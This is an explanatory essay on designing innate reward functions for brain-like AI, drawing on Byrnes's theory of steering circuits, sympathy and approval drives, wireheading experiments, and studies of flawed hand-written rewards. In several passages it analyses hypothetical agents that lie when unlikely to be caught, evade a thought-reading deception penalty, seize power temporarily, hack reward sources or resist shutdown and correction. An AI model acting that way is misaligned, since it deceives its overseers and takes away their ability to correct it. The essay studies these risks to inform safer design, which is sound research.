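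Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to the part of a tax program that lists which forms each state requires. One of the subsystem's rules might make an underfed animal feel hungry, reward it for finding food and lower its fertility. Another raises goosebumps in the cold. The reward function is part of this set of rules. A squirrel and a human may have roughly similar learning algorithms, but in his deliberately simplified example, the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards high social status.

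The genome can't refer directly to anything the animal will learn. A dark shape that expands overhead is often a bird of prey, and mice have a brainstem circuit that detects such shapes and triggers running. The genome couldn't have wired that reaction to patterns in the visual cortex, because the cortex learns those patterns and their location isn't fixed in advance. The steering subsystem therefore needs its own crude vision, which comes from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure. For the same reason, the genome can't contain a rule about debt, popularity or soy sauce unless some mechanism connects the rule to the learned concept.

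Byrnes thinks that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems, and that fruit flies have them too. Although the scheme resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory, he rejects that theory's claim that newer layers of the brain evolved on top of a reptilian core.

Atlases of cell types in the mouse brain give the division some support. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a review article posted without peer review, Chen and Macosko (2026) observe that the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, while the hypothalamus, brainstem and other deep structures have the most types of neuron. They propose that the number of types grows as N^b, where N is the number of neurons. Twice as many neurons come with less than twice as many types in learning regions, where b is below 1, and more than twice as many in steering regions, where b is above 1. A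 learning region expands by repeating a standard unit, much as engineers add weights to a neural network, while a steering region expands by adding special-purpose circuits.

The review credits Byrnes with inspiring the concept and thanks him for help with the writing, so it isn't an independent endorsement. The atlases don't depend on his theory, but they show only that deep structures contain more specialised machinery, much of which has nothing to do with reward. For example, swallowing requires a circuit that coordinates dozens of muscles with breathing, and an animal would need that circuit even if it had no reward function.

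Stimulation experiments give more direct evidence about motivation. Chen and Macosko report that stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents' steering regions can drive thirst, itch, nausea or the experience of social isolation. Electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has made human patients feel despair, shame or extreme generosity.

Songbirds provide evidence that a brain can compute reward from something it has learned. Adam Marblestone, who has proposed since 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specialised training signals, describes how this works in the magazine Asterisk. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorised one, and when the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. No fixed detector could contain the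 older bird's song, so the reward must draw on memory. But it still evaluates a sound the bird has made, which is very different from evaluating an intention to deceive.

### Doubts about reinforcement learning in the brain

Many neuroscientists doubt that reward explains most of what animals do. Sensorimotor AI (2026) reports on a debate among six researchers, most of whom estimated that standard reinforcement learning explains 10–20% of biological behaviour. The highest estimate was 20–30%. Even Adam Lowet, who argued for reinforcement learning, gave a low figure, noting that the basal ganglia, the structures most closely associated with reinforcement learning, occupy only 1.5% of human brain volume, and that a person walking or reading is usually not practising to maximise anything.

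These figures are informed guesses, since nobody has a method for measuring such a share. They are compatible with Byrnes's theory, in which the cortex learns most of what it knows by predicting its sensory input, without any reward. Reward could account for little of an animal's knowledge and still determine what the animal does with it. Tom Ringstrom raised a harder case for Byrnes in the debate: a person who decides to move to a new city and start a new career. Ringstrom gave reinforcement learning no chance of explaining how people invent goals like that. Byrnes believes that all goals ultimately come from innate drives combined with learned concepts, but he acknowledges that nobody can yet trace many human goals back to particular circuits.

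Eli Sennesh, another of the debaters, objects to the very idea of a reward function. Utility theory proves that a coherent agent behaves as if it were maximising some function, but it doesn't identify the function or explain how a brain computes it. Sennesh wants theories built on quantities with physical units, such as the net energy a foraging animal gains per unit of time. Lowet replies that engineers who build value functions explicitly have had astonishing success, and that the same idea explains both choice and learning.

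Byrnes has argued with Sennesh about the term "reward". *We need a field of Reward Function Design* describes Sennesh's objections as Byrnes understands them, though Sennesh may not have endorsed this account. Sennesh dislikes the term's implications that reward is in the environment and that the brain maximises an exponentially discounted sum of future rewards. Byrnes's theory doesn't need reward to be in the environment, because his reward function uses signals from inside the brain. He defends the term because psychologists used it long before AI researchers did, and because he thinks AI researchers would apply it to brain-like algorithms if they saw the code.

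So part of this dispute is about terminology. But Sennesh's demand for identifiable quantities matters to engineers, because they can't program "sympathy" without first choosing signals to measure and a rule for combining them.

Researchers also disagree about dopamine. In the classic account, found in many textbooks, dopamine signals the error in a prediction of reward, like the bracketed term in temporal-difference learning, and the brain learns from that signal. The Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 194 Vijay Namboodiri & Ali Mohebi* covers Namboodiri's work reassessing this account. In the transcript from The Transmitter (2024), a listener asks how his alternative, based on causal associations, compares with reinforcement learning, and calls the issue quite controversial. If the classic account is wrong, Byrnes would have to revise his view of how learning works, but the hypothalamus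 could still supply innate drives.

### Three kinds of drive

Byrnes sorts the drives that an engineer could install by whether intelligence requires them and whether humans have them.

Byrnes's first category contains whatever an agent needs to become generally intelligent, probably including curiosity. An agent that knows nothing has no reason to explore unless exploring is rewarding in itself. Once it understands the world, it can look for information because information is useful, so the programmer may be able to switch off the curiosity drive. Curiosity alone might not be enough, because an agent could spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. Byrnes therefore expects the agent to need a drive to pay attention to people, language or technology, similar to the mechanism that appears to draw newborn babies' attention to faces.

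Another category covers the remaining human drives, such as hunger, disgust, awe and the social instincts behind love, guilt and fairness. Byrnes argues that intelligence doesn't require the social instincts, because some sociopaths can carry out elaborate plans and answer questions about ethics without being motivated by it. If an agent had no innate drive that could lead it to care about ethics, he sees no reason to expect greater intelligence to make it care.

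The last category contains all other possible drives. A programmer could reward an agent for a rising bank balance, a better solar cell or an accurate prediction of stock prices, although no animal has an innate drive for any of these. It also includes a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants. Such a drive would be very useful, but Byrnes says that nobody knows how to implement it.

He expects developers to combine the drives that intelligence requires with some of these non-human ones. The required drives may not be hard to build, since software that recognises human speech already exists and curiosity has been studied extensively. A reward for the bank balance takes little effort to write, and it gives the programmers what they want until the agent becomes capable enough to borrow money or hack the bank's website. Sympathy would require years of neuroscience that isn't needed to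 build a capable agent, so developers would have good reason to put it off and might try to add it only after they had a powerful agent running.

This is a forecast about what developers will do, so they could prove it wrong by acting differently. But much of the reason to believe it is that the dangerous drives seem easy to write and useful early on, while the helpful ones seem to be neither.

The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins starts from a similar picture of the brain but concludes, in Byrnes's paraphrase, that a copy of the cortex would be harmless because, like a map, it would have no goals of its own. Byrnes agrees about the cortex but points out that anyone who wants an agent will have to connect it to some source of motivation. The system's safety then depends on that source, which Hawkins's argument leaves out.

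### LeCun's intrinsic cost module

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed an architecture with a similar division. An agent in his scheme has a learned world-model and a cost module, which assigns a number to each state of the world, including states that the agent only imagines. The agent looks for actions that keep this number low. In simplified form, the cost of a state s is

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

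In LeCun's design, the designer fixes the intrinsic cost (IC) in advance, and learning never changes it. It can represent things like pain and hunger. A trainable critic (TC) learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The intrinsic cost corresponds to innate drives and the critic to a value function, except that costs are minimized where rewards would be maximized. Marblestone notes in Asterisk that LeCun's overall picture overlaps substantially with Byrnes's.

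In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls LeCun's analysis of the module cursory and flawed, but credits him for at least having a proposal. A fixed module would prevent ordinary learning from overwriting the drives, but the designer would still have to decide what to put in it. The formula is also hard to write for drives that concern other people, because the state s is a representation the agent learns, and a formula written before training can't specify which part of it will represent a person in pain.

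### How a fixed circuit could reward a thought

Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem, and his preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) sketches how the brain might solve it. His answer starts with crude, hardwired detectors in the brainstem that respond to human faces, voices and certain kinds of touch. They signal that someone is probably nearby, but they can't detect friendship or professional reputation.

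The detectors then train a predictor, a small learning circuit that is probably in the striatum or amygdala. It takes input from the learned world-model and learns to predict the detectors' output a moment later. When a girl meets a friend, her face and voice detectors become active, and so do the neurons in her world-model that represent the friend. The predictor strengthens its connections from those neurons.

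A simplified version of the learning rule shows how this could work. Let xᵢ be the activity of one group of neurons in the world-model and wᵢ the strength of its connection to the predictor. Let d be 1 when the crude detectors register a person and 0 when they don't. The predictor's output p, and the change in each connection, are

p = Σ wᵢxᵢ

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αg(d − p)xᵢ

As in temporal-difference learning, α is the speed of learning. The new term g is a gate that turns learning on or off. Suppose α is 0.2 and one group of neurons is active whenever the girl thinks of her friend. If its connection starts at 0 and nothing else affects the predictor, ten meetings raise the connection to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. When the girl later thinks of her friend, the predictor's output is about 0.89, even if she sees and hears nobody.

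This response would fade if the predictor kept learning while the girl was alone. Each thought of the absent friend would train it toward an output of 0, and ten such thoughts would reduce the output to about 0.10. *Reward Function Design* proposes that the brain avoids this by setting the learning rate to zero when nobody is present, while the predictor continues to operate. In the formula, g is 1 while the detectors register a person and 0 otherwise.

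The rule is incomplete. If the predictor learned only when a person was present, the correct answer would be 1 in every example, so it would come to respond to anything that was usually true on those occasions, including the girl being awake. A working version would need negative examples. This is less of a problem for a predictor of something that varies while people are present, such as whether the person in front of the girl is in distress. Byrnes says his description is oversimplified, and a programmer would need more detail here than he provides.

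Once the predictor works, it gives the steering subsystem a signal with a fixed meaning, roughly "this thought is about a person". Other predictors supply signals such as "this will lead to crying" or "I am about to get goosebumps", and Marblestone reports that Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of them. A hardwired rule can combine these signals without access to the concepts behind them. For example, it could issue a penalty whenever a thought is about a person and predicts distress.

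### Generalization before and after the reward

Byrnes uses spiders to explain why a brain might need this arrangement. The genome can specify a detector for a large spider in view, but not one for the belief that a spider is behind the sofa. Both situations are dangerous and involve many of the same concepts.

An ordinary value function would at first treat a spider in view and one out of view alike, because it generalizes from one situation to similar ones. Byrnes calls this generalization downstream of the reward. But if only a visible spider ever led to a penalty, the value function would eventually learn the difference. A person who saw a spider could then feel better by closing their eyes.

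In upstream generalization, the reward signal itself spreads to similar situations. A predictor trained on visible spiders also responds to the thought of a hidden one, so the steering subsystem issues a real penalty. The value function keeps treating a hidden spider as bad because the penalties continue.

The penalty for a thought is usually weaker than the penalty for the real thing. In a discussion of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes observes that someone who expects a spider to jump out feels real unease, but an actual spider would be worse. He also imagines a spider jumping out from an exercise bike once, after which the predictor would treat exercise bikes as weak evidence of spiders. This example shows a drawback of upstream generalization. Part of the reward function now depends on what the agent happens to experience, so a programmer can no longer find every mistake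 by reading the code.

Beren Millidge has argued that empathy needs no special drive, because people respond to others' emotions as a natural consequence of learning to predict reward. In his account, a child who has been hurt learns that injuries are bad, and the same learned response applies when someone else is hurt. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that being hurt and seeing someone else hurt aren't very similar, and that brains easily attach different feelings even to similar things, as when someone likes feta but not tofu.

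If reward came only from the child's own injuries, she would easily learn to tell them from other people's, because only her own would hurt. Byrnes therefore has the better argument about an agent that keeps learning for years. Millidge's mechanism could still explain how empathy starts, or sustain it in an agent that stops learning early.

### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes's sympathy reward applies upstream generalization to other people's feelings, so it works even when a friend is far away. The effect depends on the agent's attitude to the person, and Byrnes calls the mechanism a "compassion / spite circuit". His post *Social drives 1* covers dehumanization as well as compassion, and an engineer who copied the circuit faithfully would also copy its capacity for cruelty.

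Byrnes illustrates the effect of sympathy with a series of offers from a supernatural being called Omega. On the first day, Omega will protect 100,000 people from HIV if Byrnes presses a button that puts a speck of dust in the eye of an alien he will never meet. He presses it. The deals get worse each day, until Omega offers his spouse a small bubble tea if he will destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens. He refuses, even though nobody would find out.

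If a behaviorist reward had taught an agent to break rules when it wouldn't be caught, the agent might accept the offer. Byrnes thinks he would not learn the same lesson, because the thought of the aliens' suffering brings an immediate penalty whether or not anyone finds out what he did. The example illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, because a person could also refuse on principle, and Byrnes is reporting what he thinks he would do.

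Thought alone can also trigger the approval reward, which comes from feeling admired. A person who realises an hour after a conversation that a confusing remark was a compliment gets the reward at that moment. Imagining an admiring audience brings a weaker reward, and Byrnes guesses that some people do this ten thousand times a day. He identifies the resulting feeling as pride. For example, someone whose friends like baggy jeans can feel proud of wearing them even when alone.

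An approval reward is useful in a way that an outcome reward is not, because it can make an agent care about what it is doing now. For example, a plan to restore honesty later can't satisfy an agent's pride in being honest, so this pride gives the agent less reason to seek power. But Byrnes accepts that the approval reward also creates desires about the future, such as wanting to impress a friend tomorrow, which an agent might pursue by deception. He doesn't know how to keep only the helpful kind of desire.

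The approval reward also takes its standards from the people the agent admires. One reader of *Social drives 2* objected that approval can sustain an existing norm but can't explain why people first began to punish harmless violations, such as unfashionable clothes. Byrnes responded with a two-step model in which non-social causes create the initial social dynamics. The objection implies that engineers can't rely on an approval drive alone to specify good conduct. An agent that mostly admired other AI agents could learn to be proud of things that people would find appalling.

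### The lying calculation with an internal penalty

In the earlier example, an agent that lied in a weakly checked case gained 0.8 on average after allowing for the chance of being caught. Now suppose that the reward function also imposes a penalty m when it recognises that the agent is thinking of deceiving someone, and that it recognises such thoughts with probability q. The average gain from the lie becomes

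0.8 − qm

Lying loses reward on average if qm is greater than 0.8. A penalty of 2 that works half the time is enough, because it reduces reward by an average of 1. With a penalty of 1 that works equally often, the agent would still gain an average of 0.3 by lying.

With a good reading of the agent's thoughts, the internal penalty would work equally well whether or not anyone checked the answer, which is the main advantage of a non-behaviorist reward. The penalty also arrives while the agent is considering the lie, so the agent can reject the plan before acting on it.

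False alarms raise the penalty needed, as they do for outside checks. If the circuit also penalizes honest thinking with probability f, the condition becomes (q − f)m > 0.8. With q at 0.5 and f at 0.1, the penalty m must exceed 2. An agent that often has to think about deception for legitimate reasons, such as investigating fraud, would trigger many false alarms and might learn to avoid that work.

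The calculation also assumes that q stays the same. If the agent finds a way of thinking about a lie that the predictor detects only 10% of the time, a penalty of 2 reduces its reward by only 0.2 on average, and lying gains 0.6 again. People do something similar when they avoid thinking about whoever their actions will harm. Catching lies then depends on reading the agent's thoughts, a problem researchers have begun to study by taking rewards from the internal states of language models.

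### Fitting desires to the reward

Byrnes calls the process by which reward shapes an agent's desires "sculpting." Too much sculpting makes those desires match the reward function, including its mistakes, as when an agent learns to coerce people into giving good feedback. With too little, the agent's desires depend on accidents of its early experience and may generalize badly to new situations.

Byrnes thinks that stopping updates to the agent's desires after a certain time would be too crude a compromise. If updates stopped early, the agent would have to apply childhood concepts to adult problems, and if they stopped late, it might already have learned to exploit the reward. Pausing updates only in selected situations is more promising. For example, the gate in the sympathy circuit keeps the agent from learning from a friend's absence that the friend's suffering doesn't matter.

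A gate makes one kind of reward hacking less likely by preserving what the predictor learned earlier, but it also preserves the predictor's mistakes. If the agent formed a false idea of what makes people suffer, experience gained away from people couldn't correct it. Upstream generalization involves a similar tradeoff. It leaves the agent pursuing what Byrnes calls "a diffuse soup of things" that resemble the original reward, which makes the reward harder to exploit precisely but also makes the agent's aims harder for its designers to predict.

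Rewarding an agent for its thoughts also blurs the distinction between reward hacking and goal misgeneralization. Byrnes defines the two on the assumption that a programmer can compare the reward with what the agent did. But when the reward depends on a learned predictor that reads the agent's thoughts, the reward function itself can misgeneralize.

As an alternative, one of Byrnes's readers recommends transforming the agent's goal so that it has no reason to resist being shut down or to fool its monitors. The methods for doing this assume that the agent really does maximise its reward, so training must sculpt its desires to match the reward closely. They would work poorly if designers deliberately stopped the sculpting before that point. The reader concedes that the only empirical support comes from toy models.

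Another reader proposes that an agent should treat reward as evidence about what is valuable, just as a thermometer reading is evidence about temperature. An agent that allowed for errors in its reward signal would be more cautious about irreversible actions. That would help if the agent's uncertainty was about the right thing, but not if the agent became confidently wrong or if no programmer could say what the signal was supposed to be evidence of.

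### Human instincts or controlled motives

Engineers could try to reproduce the social instincts that make people care about one another, or they could write drives that no human has, designed to keep the agent under control.

An advantage of copying human instincts is that human reward functions already produce compassion and respect for norms, at least some of the time, in agents clever enough to break those norms. Chen and Macosko add that evolution produced many opposing drives that check one another, whereas AI developers usually add a learned reward model to a network they have already trained. An agent with many drives might be less likely to take any one of them to an extreme.

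Human instincts vary a great deal, and their results include jealousy, spite and the pursuit of status. Byrnes thinks that setting almost any innate drive to an extreme strength causes serious psychological problems, and he wouldn't know how to choose the right strengths without experiments. An AI would also grow up in a different body and among different companions, so it might develop compassion for other AI agents and remain indifferent to people. Marblestone cautions in Asterisk that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence.

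A designer who used non-human motives could leave out anger and ambition. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes sketches a stripped-down agent that wants paperclips but also wants people to remain in control. The agent scores each plan on how well it fits the ideas "there will be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", then combines the two scores. If the scores count equally, a plan to seize every factory might get 1 for paperclips and 0.1 for control, an average of 0.55. A cautious plan with scores of 0.6 and 0.9 would average 0.75, so the agent would choose it.

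The wording of the second idea matters because the agent could satisfy "the humans will end up in control" by taking power now and returning it later. "The humans will remain in control" rules that out because it applies throughout the plan, not only to the final state.

However, the scores depend on finding the idea of human control in a world-model the agent built itself. Byrnes lists this as one of his doubts about inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an AI infers what people want by watching them. The programmer still has to work out which of the agent's internal variables, if any, correspond to a human or to human values. A crude detector can help the agent learn what a person is, because people have faces and voices, but nobody has suggested an equally simple detector for human control.

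Copying human instincts is therefore easier at the start, when the agent has to connect a fixed rule to a learned concept. Controlled motives would be easier to judge afterwards, because the designer would at least have clearly stated what the agent was supposed to want. For now, both are harder to specify than a reward based on an answer key or a bank balance.

### What is missing

No one has written code for a complete sympathy drive. Byrnes describes the ingredients, but a programmer would still need to know which signals the detectors use, where the negative examples come from, how the steering subsystem combines hundreds of predictions, and how large each reward should be. The predictor itself would be easy to write, since supervised learning is routine.

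Neuroscientists have not confirmed the proposed circuit in the brain either. Marblestone points to work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact after a reunion. Experiments on tickled rats have also found circuits involved in laughter. These results support the claim that the hypothalamus contains social drives, but they don't establish that a gated predictor lets the brain respond to the thought of an absent friend.

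Byrnes says his theory needs much more experimental data, especially maps of the connections between neurons. Marblestone thinks testing and refining it would probably take large brain-mapping projects and several years. He suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. This comparison could show which parts of a circuit matter, but not whether the same parts would work in a machine.

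Engineers also lack a safe way to test a designed drive. They could train a weak agent with a sympathy drive and watch how it treats people, but it might behave well only because it had no opportunity to behave badly. A more capable agent could face choices that never arose in the test, and it might be able to resist correction, so its designers could not rely on trial and error even to set the strength of a drive.

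In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says he has no elegant resolution to the tradeoff between too much sculpting and too little. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he writes that AI researchers have clarified the alignment problem but have "no good solution". He wants more people to look for a reward function that would make an agent care about human welfare, and says it would also be good to know if none exists.

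## How innate and hand-written rewards hold up in animals, people and simulations

Engineers have no brain-like AGI to test a designed drive on, so the nearest evidence comes from animals and people, whose innate drives evolved, and from simulated agents, whose rewards researchers wrote by hand. Nobody can rewrite the drives of an animal or person and see how the same life would have gone differently. Researchers can rerun a simulation thousands of times, but the simulated agents are far too simple to deceive anyone.

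### Rats that could switch on their own reward

The best-known experiment on direct access to reward began with a chance observation at McGill University. The psychologist James Olds was giving quarter-second bursts of current to a rat in an open enclosure, through an electrode in its brain. He noticed that the rat kept going back to the spot where the last burst had come, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999). Olds and Milner then let rats deliver the current themselves by pressing a pedal (*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions of rat brain*, 1954).

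According to the revision site SimpleStudy, rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region deep in the front of the brain, spent 75–92% of the time responding while the pedal delivered current and 6–21% after the experimenters switched it off. The drop indicates that the rats were working for the current and not just exploring the pedal. Olds later reported, according to a Macmillan textbook caption, that some rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour. Bursten and Delgado (1958) extended the finding to monkeys in *Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey*.

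Many psychologists then thought reward was relief from a need such as hunger. Olds pointed out that his animals worked to turn stimulation on even when they needed nothing. If a designer makes food rewarding only when energy is low, that rule will limit eating, but it can't limit electrical stimulation applied downstream of it.

Experimenters implanted the electrodes, and the rats discovered by trial and error what the pedal did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a learner will exploit a reward signal after stumbling on a way to control it. It is much weaker evidence for Byrnes's fear that an agent would work out in advance how to seize its reward signal and then do it.

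### One drug, two designers

Addictive drugs act chemically on people much as the pedal acted on the rats. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) credits the 1954 paper with shaping current ideas of addiction. Unlike the rats, many people hear about the drug first and decide not to try it. Byrnes uses this as his example of goal misgeneralization.

Evolution has no intentions, but it selected drives for their effect on reproduction, so we can treat reproduction as the designer's aim. How we judge a behaviour then depends on whose aim we use.

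| Behaviour | Judged by reproduction | Judged by the person's own aims |
|---|---|---|
| Taking an addictive drug and neglecting everything else | Reward hacking | Reward hacking |
| Refusing the drug | The person escapes the reward function, with a good result | Success |
| Having sex with contraception | Reward hacking | Success |

A reward function can differ from its designer's aim. Refusing the drug, for example, goes against the person's reward function but probably helps them survive and raise children. A programmer could not count on an agent to ignore its reward function only when the function is wrong, because the agent may also ignore it at other times.

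People refuse drugs for many reasons, such as fear of prison or a desire for their friends' respect, and both motives plausibly come from other innate drives. This weakens the example, because one part of the reward function may have outweighed another, and the person may still have been following the function as a whole. Refusal still shows that people can turn down a large reward they have never experienced, which the rats had no chance to do.

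Contraception is a clearer failure of the original design. For most of human history, sex led to children often enough that a drive for sex served reproduction. A direct reward for having more descendants would have been hard to encode in the genome, because the number of descendants is a learned concept. Once people were intelligent enough to understand how conception works, they could enjoy sex while preventing pregnancy, which widened the gap between the drive and its evolutionary function.

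A similar gap can mislead an animal without any cleverness on its part. In the study of animal behaviour, a "supernormal stimulus" is an artificial object that triggers an instinct more strongly than the natural object does. The classic example is a shorebird that tries to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of its own. Preferring larger eggs does no harm while all the available eggs are of natural size, but it fails when someone introduces an egg larger than any that existed while the instinct was evolving.

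The egg and the contraceptive are both false positives for drives that had worked well for a very long time before the environment changed. A long record of success is weak evidence that a drive will work in new situations. An AGI would create many such situations by inventing things, as people did.

### People without typical social drives

If people care about one another because of social drives, people without those drives should be able to understand others without caring about them. Byrnes imagines someone who sees Ahmed in a queue and learns that he wants ice cream and that queueing gets it. An observer without social drives can use this knowledge if they happen to want ice cream too. Most people would also feel a slight pull to copy Ahmed, and a stronger one if they admired him.

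Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people have innate drives that make empathy and following norms rewarding in themselves, though he cites no study for the figure. He argues that sociopaths can be good at understanding what other people are thinking, just as hunters predict the movements of animals they intend to kill. He also cites *The Psychopath Test*, a book by the journalist Jon Ronson, in which someone compares a psychopath's empathy sessions to "an empathy-faking finishing school". Byrnes says appeals to self-interest work better than such sessions, especially appeals to the wish to stay out of prison.

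These cases support his claim that intelligence and ordinary social experience alone don't create concern for others. They also fit the earlier calculation about lying, because a person who behaves well to avoid prison has less reason to do so when nobody can catch them. But an anecdote from a popular book can't establish why the sessions failed, and people called sociopaths may differ from others in more than their social drives.

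The few per cent of cases in which a drive fails to develop properly matter more for AI than for people. Suppose this happens in one agent in twenty. Among a thousand agents that each grew up separately, there would be about fifty failures, and the other agents could watch for them, as societies do with dangerous people. If a company instead trained one agent and copied it a thousand times, either all the copies would have the failure or none would.

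Even when the drives develop normally, they don't always protect people. To explain why people should worry about powerful AI, Byrnes recalls that Europeans who reached the Americas could have traded peacefully but often killed or enslaved the inhabitants. Most of those Europeans presumably had ordinary social drives. He also notes that working adults don't kill their pets or frail parents to take what they have, although they could. Human drives thus keep powerful people from harming some who are weaker but not others, and an engineer would need to know why before copying those drives.

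### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Engineers who write a reward by hand can at least read it before training. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined how well experts write such rewards by reviewing 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train simulated drivers. They studied ten of these closely. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the total reward both for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that never leaves its parking place.

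Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total. A toy example from Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* shows how this happens. If a car earns +1 for each of four stretches of road and –1 for then crashing, the drive earns +3 and staying parked earns 0. Rewarding progress and penalizing crashes both look sensible, but the designer hasn't added up the terms over a whole drive.

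The other two functions ranked the drives correctly, so Knox and colleagues applied a harder test. They asked how often a car could crash before staying parked would earn more. Suppose that a completed trip earns 10, parking earns 0 and a crash earns –50, and that p is the chance of completing the trip. Driving and parking earn the same on average when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 5/6, so the reward function favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. To favour only cars that crash less than once in 100,000 trips, the designer would need a penalty of about one million. But some training algorithms clip every reward to a fixed range, and if the range is –1 to 1, that penalty becomes –1.

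Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could count as acceptable while crashing about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimated for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The human estimate is rough. The functions came from research projects, not cars on public roads, and one was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. However, the gap is far too large for errors in the estimate to explain.

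A huge penalty for crashing might teach a beginner never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this danger but suggest keeping the true penalty fixed and adding a separate reward that offsets part of it early in training. The designer would remove this extra reward as the driving improves. This keeps the definition of good driving separate from the help a learner needs.

### Hints and loops

Reward shaping gives a learner extra reward to guide it. At least 13 of the 19 driving publications used it, for example by rewarding cars for keeping to the centre of the lane or penalizing them for changing lanes. This behaviour usually goes with good driving, but a car sometimes has to change lanes to avoid a pedestrian. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping described its shaping rewards separately from its true ones.

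Shaping can also reward an agent for never finishing. Suppose an agent on a grid has to reach a goal, and gets +1 for every step towards it and 0 for every other step. The agent can collect points forever by stepping forward and back, whereas reaching the goal would end the rewards. A reward of –1 per step until the agent reaches the goal gives no hints about which way to go, but the total is simply minus the number of steps taken.

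There is a safe way to give hints. The designer assigns each situation s a potential Φ(s), such as minus the distance to the goal, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ equal to 1, a step forward earns an extra point and a step back loses one, so pacing back and forth gains nothing. When γ is below 1 and the task never ends, the extra terms cancel along the path, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. The total reward for every plan from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, and the plans' ranking stays the same.

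Ordinary shaping can still be useful when engineers watch the results closely. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained its Dota 2 players with a weighted mix of game signals that experts had chosen. A version whose reward depended only on winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly. Sony rewarded its Gran Turismo agents for progress round the track, and some learned to follow a fast opponent without risking an overtake. The designers noticed this and added a reward for passing. The train-and-correct loop worked as intended here, in a game where they could see the fault and restart.

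### The hungry and thirsty agent

In 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto searched for the internal reward function that led a simulated learning agent to the highest score. The agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score, which stands in for evolutionary fitness, is the number of steps it spends without hunger.

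*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports the best function from that search and uses a version of the same task to study human designers. One participant, P25, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and that quenching thirst was better than satisfying hunger.

| State of the agent | Contribution to score | Best reward in the 2009 search | P25's reward |
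|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 1.0 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The reward found by the search gives the agent a small innate reason to drink, because quenching thirst reduces the penalty from 0.05 to 0.01. But a hungry agent that stays at the water still loses 0.01 at every step, so it has a reason to leave. By contrast, P25's agent earns 0.3 on each step that it is hungry and not thirsty, so its best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever.

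The search also gave a higher reward for being fed and thirsty than for being fed and comfortable, though few people would say the first state is better for the creature. A reward can work well without ranking states by desirability, because its effect depends on the total that accumulates over time. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of their participants ranked states as P25 did, and only about 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

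The study had 30 participants, mostly doctoral students with experience of reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. After the first 12 struggled, the researchers reduced the grid to four by four. Even so, 53% of all participants submitted a reward that failed to encode the task for at least one placement of food and water. 83% of the rewards worked when the food and water were close together, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners.

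Distance matters because an agent may become thirsty on the way to the food. If the food is three steps from the water, the chance of arriving without thirst is 0.9³, or about 73%. At nine steps, the longest distance on the smaller grid, it is about 39%. One participant's reward function gave 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty and 1.0 for being neither. It worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but in a layout that differed only in placing them farther apart, the agent got more reward by staying at the water and remaining hungry.

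### Rewards fitted to one learner

Booth and colleagues also tested whether a good reward stays good when the learner changes. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked these by how well the agents did at the real task. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the reward functions again. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and –1 for opposite orders.

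Changing the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. In a smaller comparison of 107 functions across four algorithms, the highest tau for any pair was 0.25. How well a reward worked for one learner therefore barely predicted how well it would work for another. This is partly because performance was measured throughout training, so a reward that described the right task could still do badly if the agent learned too slowly.

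Trial and error makes designers likely to fit a reward to one learner without noticing. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. In the main study, 15 of the 22 participants eligible for this analysis had overfitted, meaning they had tried and rejected a reward that did significantly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "significantly better" was fairly low, about four extra well-fed steps in a 200-step episode, but some losses were much larger. With one algorithm, one participant's early reward averaged about 28 well-fed steps per episode, while their final choice averaged about 0.2.

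Nearly all the participants (97%) added hints, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain score alone. Among the 107 functions, the plain score was the best reward for two of the four algorithms. These results come from one small grid world with a known score, so the percentages may not carry over to other tasks. A designed sympathy drive would be harder to check than these reward functions, because there is no agreed score for sympathy.

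### Comparing a reward with people's preferences

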